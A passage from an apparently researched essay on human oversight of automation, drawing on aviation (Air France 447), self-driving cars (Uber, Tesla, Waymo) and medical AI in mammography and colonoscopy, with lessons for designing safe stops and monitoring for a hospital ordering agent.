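In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot must lower the nose. The flying copilot mostly pulled it up instead. When he did correctly push the nose down for a while, the speed readings became valid, which set off the stall warning again.

This was a severe case of the out-of-the-loop problem, even though a light and a loud alarm signalled the autopilot's disconnection at once. The alarm indicated only that the autopilot had disconnected. No message identified the speed readings as unreliable, and the pilots never began the procedure for that fault. The BEA considers their surprise normal for any crew. It attributes their excessive first control inputs partly to this surprise and partly to a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The monitoring copilot had flown 204 hours in the previous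 six months but had made only nine landings. The pilots had rehearsed a loss of speed readings a few months earlier, but the exercise included none of the error messages that appeared during this flight.

The second pilot helped less than the design assumed. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but then went back to diagnosing the fault, and his intervention was too weak to correct the error. Each pilot had his own small control stick, and neither could easily see how the other was moving his.

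Problems with the probes had also appeared in earlier incident reports. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France already knew about these weaknesses and had begun replacing the probes two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and confirmed that the failure was severe, but decided not to require the replacement.

One accident is not enough to estimate how often such handovers go wrong, but the BEA also reviewed other flights whose crews lost their speed readings in cruise. Its review suggests that none of those crews used the emergency manoeuvre either. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The weakness was therefore not unique to these pilots, and hiring better ones would not have reliably fixed it.

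### Cars that a person must watch

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

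The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

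Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any hard braking, to avoid violent stops after false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake at full force just to make a crash less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

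The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but it also blames Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which left the remaining operator as the main protection against the software's errors. Uber had evidence that this protection was weak, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018, even though it rarely checked its in-car videos.

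After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. The system can catch an operator looking at a phone, but it cannot detect whether she understands what she sees on the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers on a track with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After half an hour, the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

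Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19% to 39%. Some drivers may also have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt on a test track. But the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and this did not prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues, who worked for Volvo, concluded that drivers must understand that they need to act, and that looking is not enough. Tracking a hospital pharmacist's eyes would have the same limitation, because she could look straight at a daily methotrexate order and expect the agent to be right.

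*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) reports a simulator experiment in which 48 drivers had automatic emergency brakes that missed hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms. Drivers with less sensitive brakes were more vigilant and performed better during a potentially fatal failure. Drivers did worse as the car took over more of the driving, whichever kind of brakes they had.

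This supports the idea that people watch more closely when they see a system fail, but it is a poor argument for making brakes less sensitive. A driver who catches half of the hazards that sensitive brakes miss would have to catch 90% of the missed hazards to be equally safe with brakes that miss five times as many.

Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require constant supervision. They often described taking over before an expected failure, especially at turns and around obstacles, though some also described becoming complacent. Nordhoff recruited them mainly from online Tesla communities, so they probably knew the systems' weaknesses better than most drivers. Their accounts also leave out failures they did not anticipate.

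American safety agencies have found driver supervision inadequate in several cases. The NTSB cited inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for what Autopilot let them do, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had been enough.

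### Cars that stop by themselves

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Remote staff help the cars but do not drive them or watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car sends a request when it needs information and keeps driving while it waits for the answer, which its software can use or reject. Staff might tell the car whether a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle.

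In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests to these staff before a person answers. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to pull over somewhere safe. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, also requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers their requests.

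Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43. The cars covered more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles per staff hour. Nobody could watch 43 cars at once, but one person can respond to their requests if these are infrequent and short. This also avoids much of the vigilance problem, because each request directs the person to a specific situation.

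Outsiders cannot check how much the cars depend on remote staff. Waymo treats the number of requests per mile as a trade secret, and Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the whole industry for a lack of transparency and a "patchwork of safety practices". If requests surge during a power cut or a storm, the average of 43 cars per person is a poor guide to how long each car will wait. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will take cars out of service if necessary.

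In September 2026, Waymo reported on 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injury than its human benchmark, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, with roughly 185 recorded compared with about 1,025 expected from the benchmark.

The benchmark is the number of crashes, regardless of fault, that human drivers would have at their average rate over the same distance in the same areas. That average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison does not show how Waymo would do against a sober driver in a new car. In data to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 47, which implies about three where the benchmark predicts 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, allowing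 only for chance, though even 82% would be a large improvement. Deaths are too rare to assess separately, since human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused only about three in 270 million miles.

The record is less informative about freeways, because Waymo says its human benchmarks cover surface streets. Waymo's most conspicuous recent failures happened on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars after several drove into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

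In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the department's reasons: three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways until it had a final fix.

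Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, so these incidents barely affect its crash statistics. They are still serious because people work in closed lanes. Like the hospital agent's confident errors, they also go unnoticed when oversight depends on the system requesting help. Nothing prompts a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one to send a request, and no remote worker is watching for the mistake.

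### Is it safer to remove the driver?

A driver who catches even a few of a car's errors should make it safer, as long as she causes no new ones. In Victor's experiment, 72% of the drivers avoided the crash. If drivers did equally well on real roads, a car without a driver could make at most 28% as many dangerous errors to be as safe. Waymo still puts specialists behind the wheel when it starts using a new type of vehicle.

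The case for removing the driver depends on how her presence changes the rest of the design. Uber delayed its car's braking partly because it expected the operator to act, and it ran the tests without Volvo's emergency brakes. A company that cannot count on a driver has to solve those problems before it carries passengers. Waymo's results suggest that driverless cars can work very well on city streets, but they do not show that removing the driver caused the improvement, because Waymo's cars also have different sensors, software and routes from the cars that people supervise. Nobody has published a comparison of the same automated system with and without a supervising driver.

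The second design requires far more of the car. Even when nobody answers, it must detect that it has reached its limits, keep enough steering, braking and sensing to stop after a fault, and choose a safe place to stop. Stopping in a fast lane can be as dangerous as carrying on, which is presumably why Waymo built its 2-mile-an-hour tool. A company whose cars cannot meet these requirements on some roads should keep them off those roads, as Waymo has now done with freeways.

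Partial automation is probably most hazardous when it works well enough for people to stop watching but still needs them to step in within seconds. Air France 447 and the Tempe crash both fit this pattern, although the pilots were far better trained and had more time than the Tempe driver.

### Agents with nowhere to pull over

Pulling over usually ends the danger in an automated car, but a software agent that stops halfway through a task may create one. Suppose the hospital's agent halts while switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, after cancelling the old drug but before ordering the new one. The patient would then have no protection against clots, though every screen may look normal.

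Engineers can build a safe stop into a task like this. The pharmacy system could accept the two changes only as a pair, so that an interrupted switch leaves the old prescription running. For longer tasks, engineers could mark the points where the agent can stop without leaving work half done, and require it to have everything it needs before continuing past each one. Some tasks have no safe stopping point. If delay is as harmful as a wrong action, the hospital should give the task to the agent only if staff can do it themselves at once.

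It also matters whether the trigger for stopping depends on the agent's confidence. A car can detect a lost connection or a failed sensor without judging its own driving. The pharmacy system could likewise halt the agent when a laboratory feed stops sending data or when the weight in an order differs from the ward's record.

Zoox's policy of matching the number of cars to its staff also applies to the pharmacist's agent. If a faulty update raised her 48 daily flags to 480, reviewing them at two minutes each would take 16 hours. The system should then slow or stop the agent so that she does not have to clear each flag in a few seconds.

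When the agent hands work back, its last message should list what it has finished, what remains and which data are in doubt. The Air France pilots had to work this out from a series of alarms. The hospital's outage rehearsals should include the confusing messages and missing records of a real failure, because staff who rehearse without them may not be prepared for one.

Hospitals that use the same agent share its faults, as Waymo's 4,488 cars did. A near miss at one hospital is evidence about all the others, but it helps them only if the hospital reports it and someone has the authority to restrict the agent everywhere. The history of the A330's speed probes shows that knowing about a fault is not enough. Until the provider has fixed and retested the agent, each hospital can withdraw the agent's permission to order the drugs concerned and let it continue its other work.

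## Medical diagnosis

Pilots and drivers usually learn within minutes that their automation has failed. A radiologist who overlooks a breast cancer may not learn of it until the patient finds a lump two years later. Disease is also rare in screening. In a recent Swedish trial, radiologists working without AI found five cancers per 1,000 women. The clinician also makes the diagnosis herself rather than just approving or rejecting the software's work, and the software's output can influence her judgment.

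The calculation used for the hospital's ordering agent therefore needs an extra term. Let *m* be the share of cancers the AI misses, *h* the share of those that the clinician finds anyway, and *o* the share of the AI's correct findings that she dismisses. Then

$$\text{share of cancers missed} = m\,(1-h) + (1-m)\,o$$

### When the AI is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, and gave them suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

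| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated only five or six of the 12 correctly. Every reading came with a suggestion, though, so part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

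In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied how a commercial AI system's own mistakes affected ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six.

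Eye tracking showed that the readers fixed their gaze on these cancers slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times a second, against 0.47 without it). This change is probably too small to explain the whole loss, so the readers may also have judged what they saw differently. All of them read the scans without AI first, but familiarity with the scans should have improved the second reading.

The same readers handled false alarms well, correctly clearing 39% of the healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. However, scans with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read instead of 25. Less experienced readers may also find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation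 bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, false alarms cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but had no such effect on very experienced readers.

Forming an opinion before seeing an AI's advice may not do much to protect radiologists from its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they gave their own answer first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 33.9%. Both figures fell by roughly half when radiologists were shown heatmaps of the areas that had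 influenced the AI, but this was the last of three phases, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors despite their 20 hours of training in AI.

### Dismissing the AI when it is right

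Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women, and radiologists met to discuss any scan that a radiologist or the AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the other group.

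Multiplying these figures gives about one cancer found per 100 flags from the AI alone and about one per 200 flags from a single radiologist. The radiologists may therefore have been too quick to dismiss the AI. But they may have had good reason, because signs that only an AI notices can be hard for a person to confirm. Data on later cancers among the women they did not recall would help settle the question.

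Wrong suggestions can do harm even when AI improves screening overall. Suppose the AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers find 39% of those instead of the 71% they would find without the AI. They then miss 3.2 more cancers in every 100. They still find more cancers overall if the AI raises their detection rate for the other 90 by more than about 3.6 percentage points. Experiments with many planted errors cannot show whether it does.

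### The MASAI trial

MASAI, another Swedish trial, tested this on women attending ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to The Hospitalist, one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening reduced the number of readings by 44% and that radiologists using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading.

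Finding more cancers is reassuring only if fewer, or at least no more, slip through. The final analysis therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

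| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% range from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if the trial could rule out a rise of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

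In the trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. Even so, the trial is much better evidence about patients' outcomes than the experiments with wrong suggestions.

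### What sorting does to the reader's work

Sorting scans by risk changes how many scans a radiologist reads and how often those scans contain cancer. The table uses invented figures. It assumes 60 cancers in 10,000 scans and a high-risk group that contains 8% of the scans and 70% of the cancers.

| Group | Scans | Cancers | Scans per cancer | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, unsorted | 10,000 | 60 | 167 | 20,000 |
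| High risk, two readers | 800 | 42 | 19 | 1,600 |
| Lower risk, one reader | 9,200 | 18 | 511 | 9,200 |

Sorting cuts the readings by 46%. It also makes cancer nine times as common in the high-risk group and about a third as common in the rest. A radiologist reading the other scans has no colleague to catch what she misses and knows that the AI rated them lower-risk. The prevalence effect would make her more likely to miss the 18 cancers among them. MASAI's overall result suggests that better detection elsewhere can outweigh such losses, but it does not show how well radiologists read the lower-risk scans.

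Removing low-risk scans from the reader's work has the opposite effect on rarity. If the AI removes a share *r* of the scans, containing a share *q* of the cancers, the share of the remaining scans with cancer becomes

$$p' = p \times \frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

Jeremy Wolfe, whose baggage experiments were discussed earlier, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if AI removed half the scans, the share with cancer would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%. To reach 10%, the AI would have to remove 96% of scans without losing any cancers. Sorting can save a great deal of reading, but most of the scans the reader sees will still be healthy.

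### Do clinicians lose skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to find growths in the bowel. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same 19 doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 done without AI in the three months afterwards.

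Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

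The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Doctors may have been more hurried (there were no data on how long they spent looking), or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, which would be expected if those earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

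The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. Busier schedules or different patients could have lowered both rates, as could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the missing growths were probably mostly less dangerous.

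Later studies have not reproduced the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
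|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rate was almost the same after they had used the AI as before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the doctors in their own study had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Their study would have missed a change in the detection of very small polyps, and its 95% range for experienced doctors includes a moderate loss.

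*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese centre that put AI in half its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. But according to a published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention towards trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could also explain the result.

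The Polish result seems more likely to reflect reduced effort on days without AI than lost skill, since the doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience and the comparison covered only a few months. Nobody has tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues call for trials that randomly switch doctors between working with and without AI. Meanwhile, a clinic can schedule some sessions without AI and track detection in them, adjusting for the patients' age, sex and reason for the test.

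Tiredness may also reduce the benefit of AI as the day goes on. In *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, researchers in Montreal analysed 1,700 colonoscopies. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40% all day.

### Four ways to combine clinician and AI

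| Arrangement | Errors that can escape | Monitoring that would reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of two readers | Cancers that both miss, and correct AI flags that radiologists dismiss | Later cancers among women flagged only by the AI |
| AI sorts scans for one or two readers | Cancers with a low score that the single reader misses | Interval cancers by risk score, and second readings of a sample of low-score scans |
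| AI clears normal scans alone | Every cancer that the AI clears | Regular tests on known cancers, and human reading of a sample of cleared scans |
| Clinician reads first, then sees the AI's advice | Cancers that both miss, and correct first answers changed to wrong ones | A locked record of the first answer, compared with the final one and the eventual diagnosis |

ScreenTrustCAD tested the first arrangement, replacing one of two radiologists with AI. One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, although the radiologists' reluctance to recall women flagged only by the AI may have reduced the gain.

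Letting the AI clear scans without human review saves the most work. Ridley (2026), in *Week in Review*, reports a Spanish study in which radiologists read only about a third of the scans and the cancer detection rate rose by 15%. But radiologists cannot catch cancers that the AI misses in scans they don't read. In a trial that Sánchez cites, an AI system that screened for diabetic eye disease without a specialist detected 87.2% of cases and labeled the rest, about one in eight, as healthy.

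Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a study of more than 30,000 breast scans in which the AI's "normal" results were about as reliable as radiologists'. Reliability here meant the share of cleared patients who had no cancer. This common reassurance about cleared scans is weaker than it sounds, because that share is high for almost any program when cancer is rare. A clinic needs to know what share of cancers the AI marks as normal.

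It is difficult to measure how often an AI misses cancers by sampling the scans it has cleared. By the rule of three, readers would have to check about 6,000 cleared scans and find no visible cancers to show that fewer than one in 2,000 contains one. A test on 200 known cancers would measure the AI's catch rate to within about four percentage points if it catches 90%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a radiologist who recommends that each institution regularly test the AI on patients like its own, since updates to the AI or the scanner can change the AI's performance without anyone noticing.

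Interval cancers are a more direct measure of harm, but they appear late and in small numbers. A clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 16. Chance alone could produce from 9 to 24, so a 50% rise might not stand out. The clinic might also have replaced the software by the time it had counted them. Clinics therefore need to pool their results and record which software version read each scan.

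Of the four, having AI sort scans while a person still reads every one has the best evidence, because MASAI followed women long enough to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. However, that evidence comes from one country and one AI system. Pesapane's results are a reason not to rely on the clinician's first answer as a safeguard.

### Agents that order tests or triage patients

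A clinician can check a mark or score from scan-reading software by looking at the scan, but checking a language model's diagnosis may take the same reasoning as making it. Sánchez suggests this as one reason why access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' scores on written cases in a trial with 50 doctors (76% with it, 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test this explanation, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

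An agent that orders tests or decides who needs urgent care also acts on its diagnosis. None of the nine main studies in Sánchez's October 2026 review tested such an agent in ordinary care. Other trials may well exist, because one author chose the studies and the review concentrates on doctors' diagnostic work. The Utah prescription service described at the start is closer to a clinical agent, but the figures given there cover completed requests, not undetected errors.

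The closest evidence in the review is about alerts. In a trial at four stroke centres, software that detected blocked brain arteries and messaged the treatment team shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. The trial was not designed to test whether patients recovered better.

A widely used sepsis alert did much worse. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't recognised how poorly it worked, since each saw only one patient at a time. A hospital with a triage agent would have to follow the patients the agent sent home or marked as routine, as well as those it sent to a doctor.
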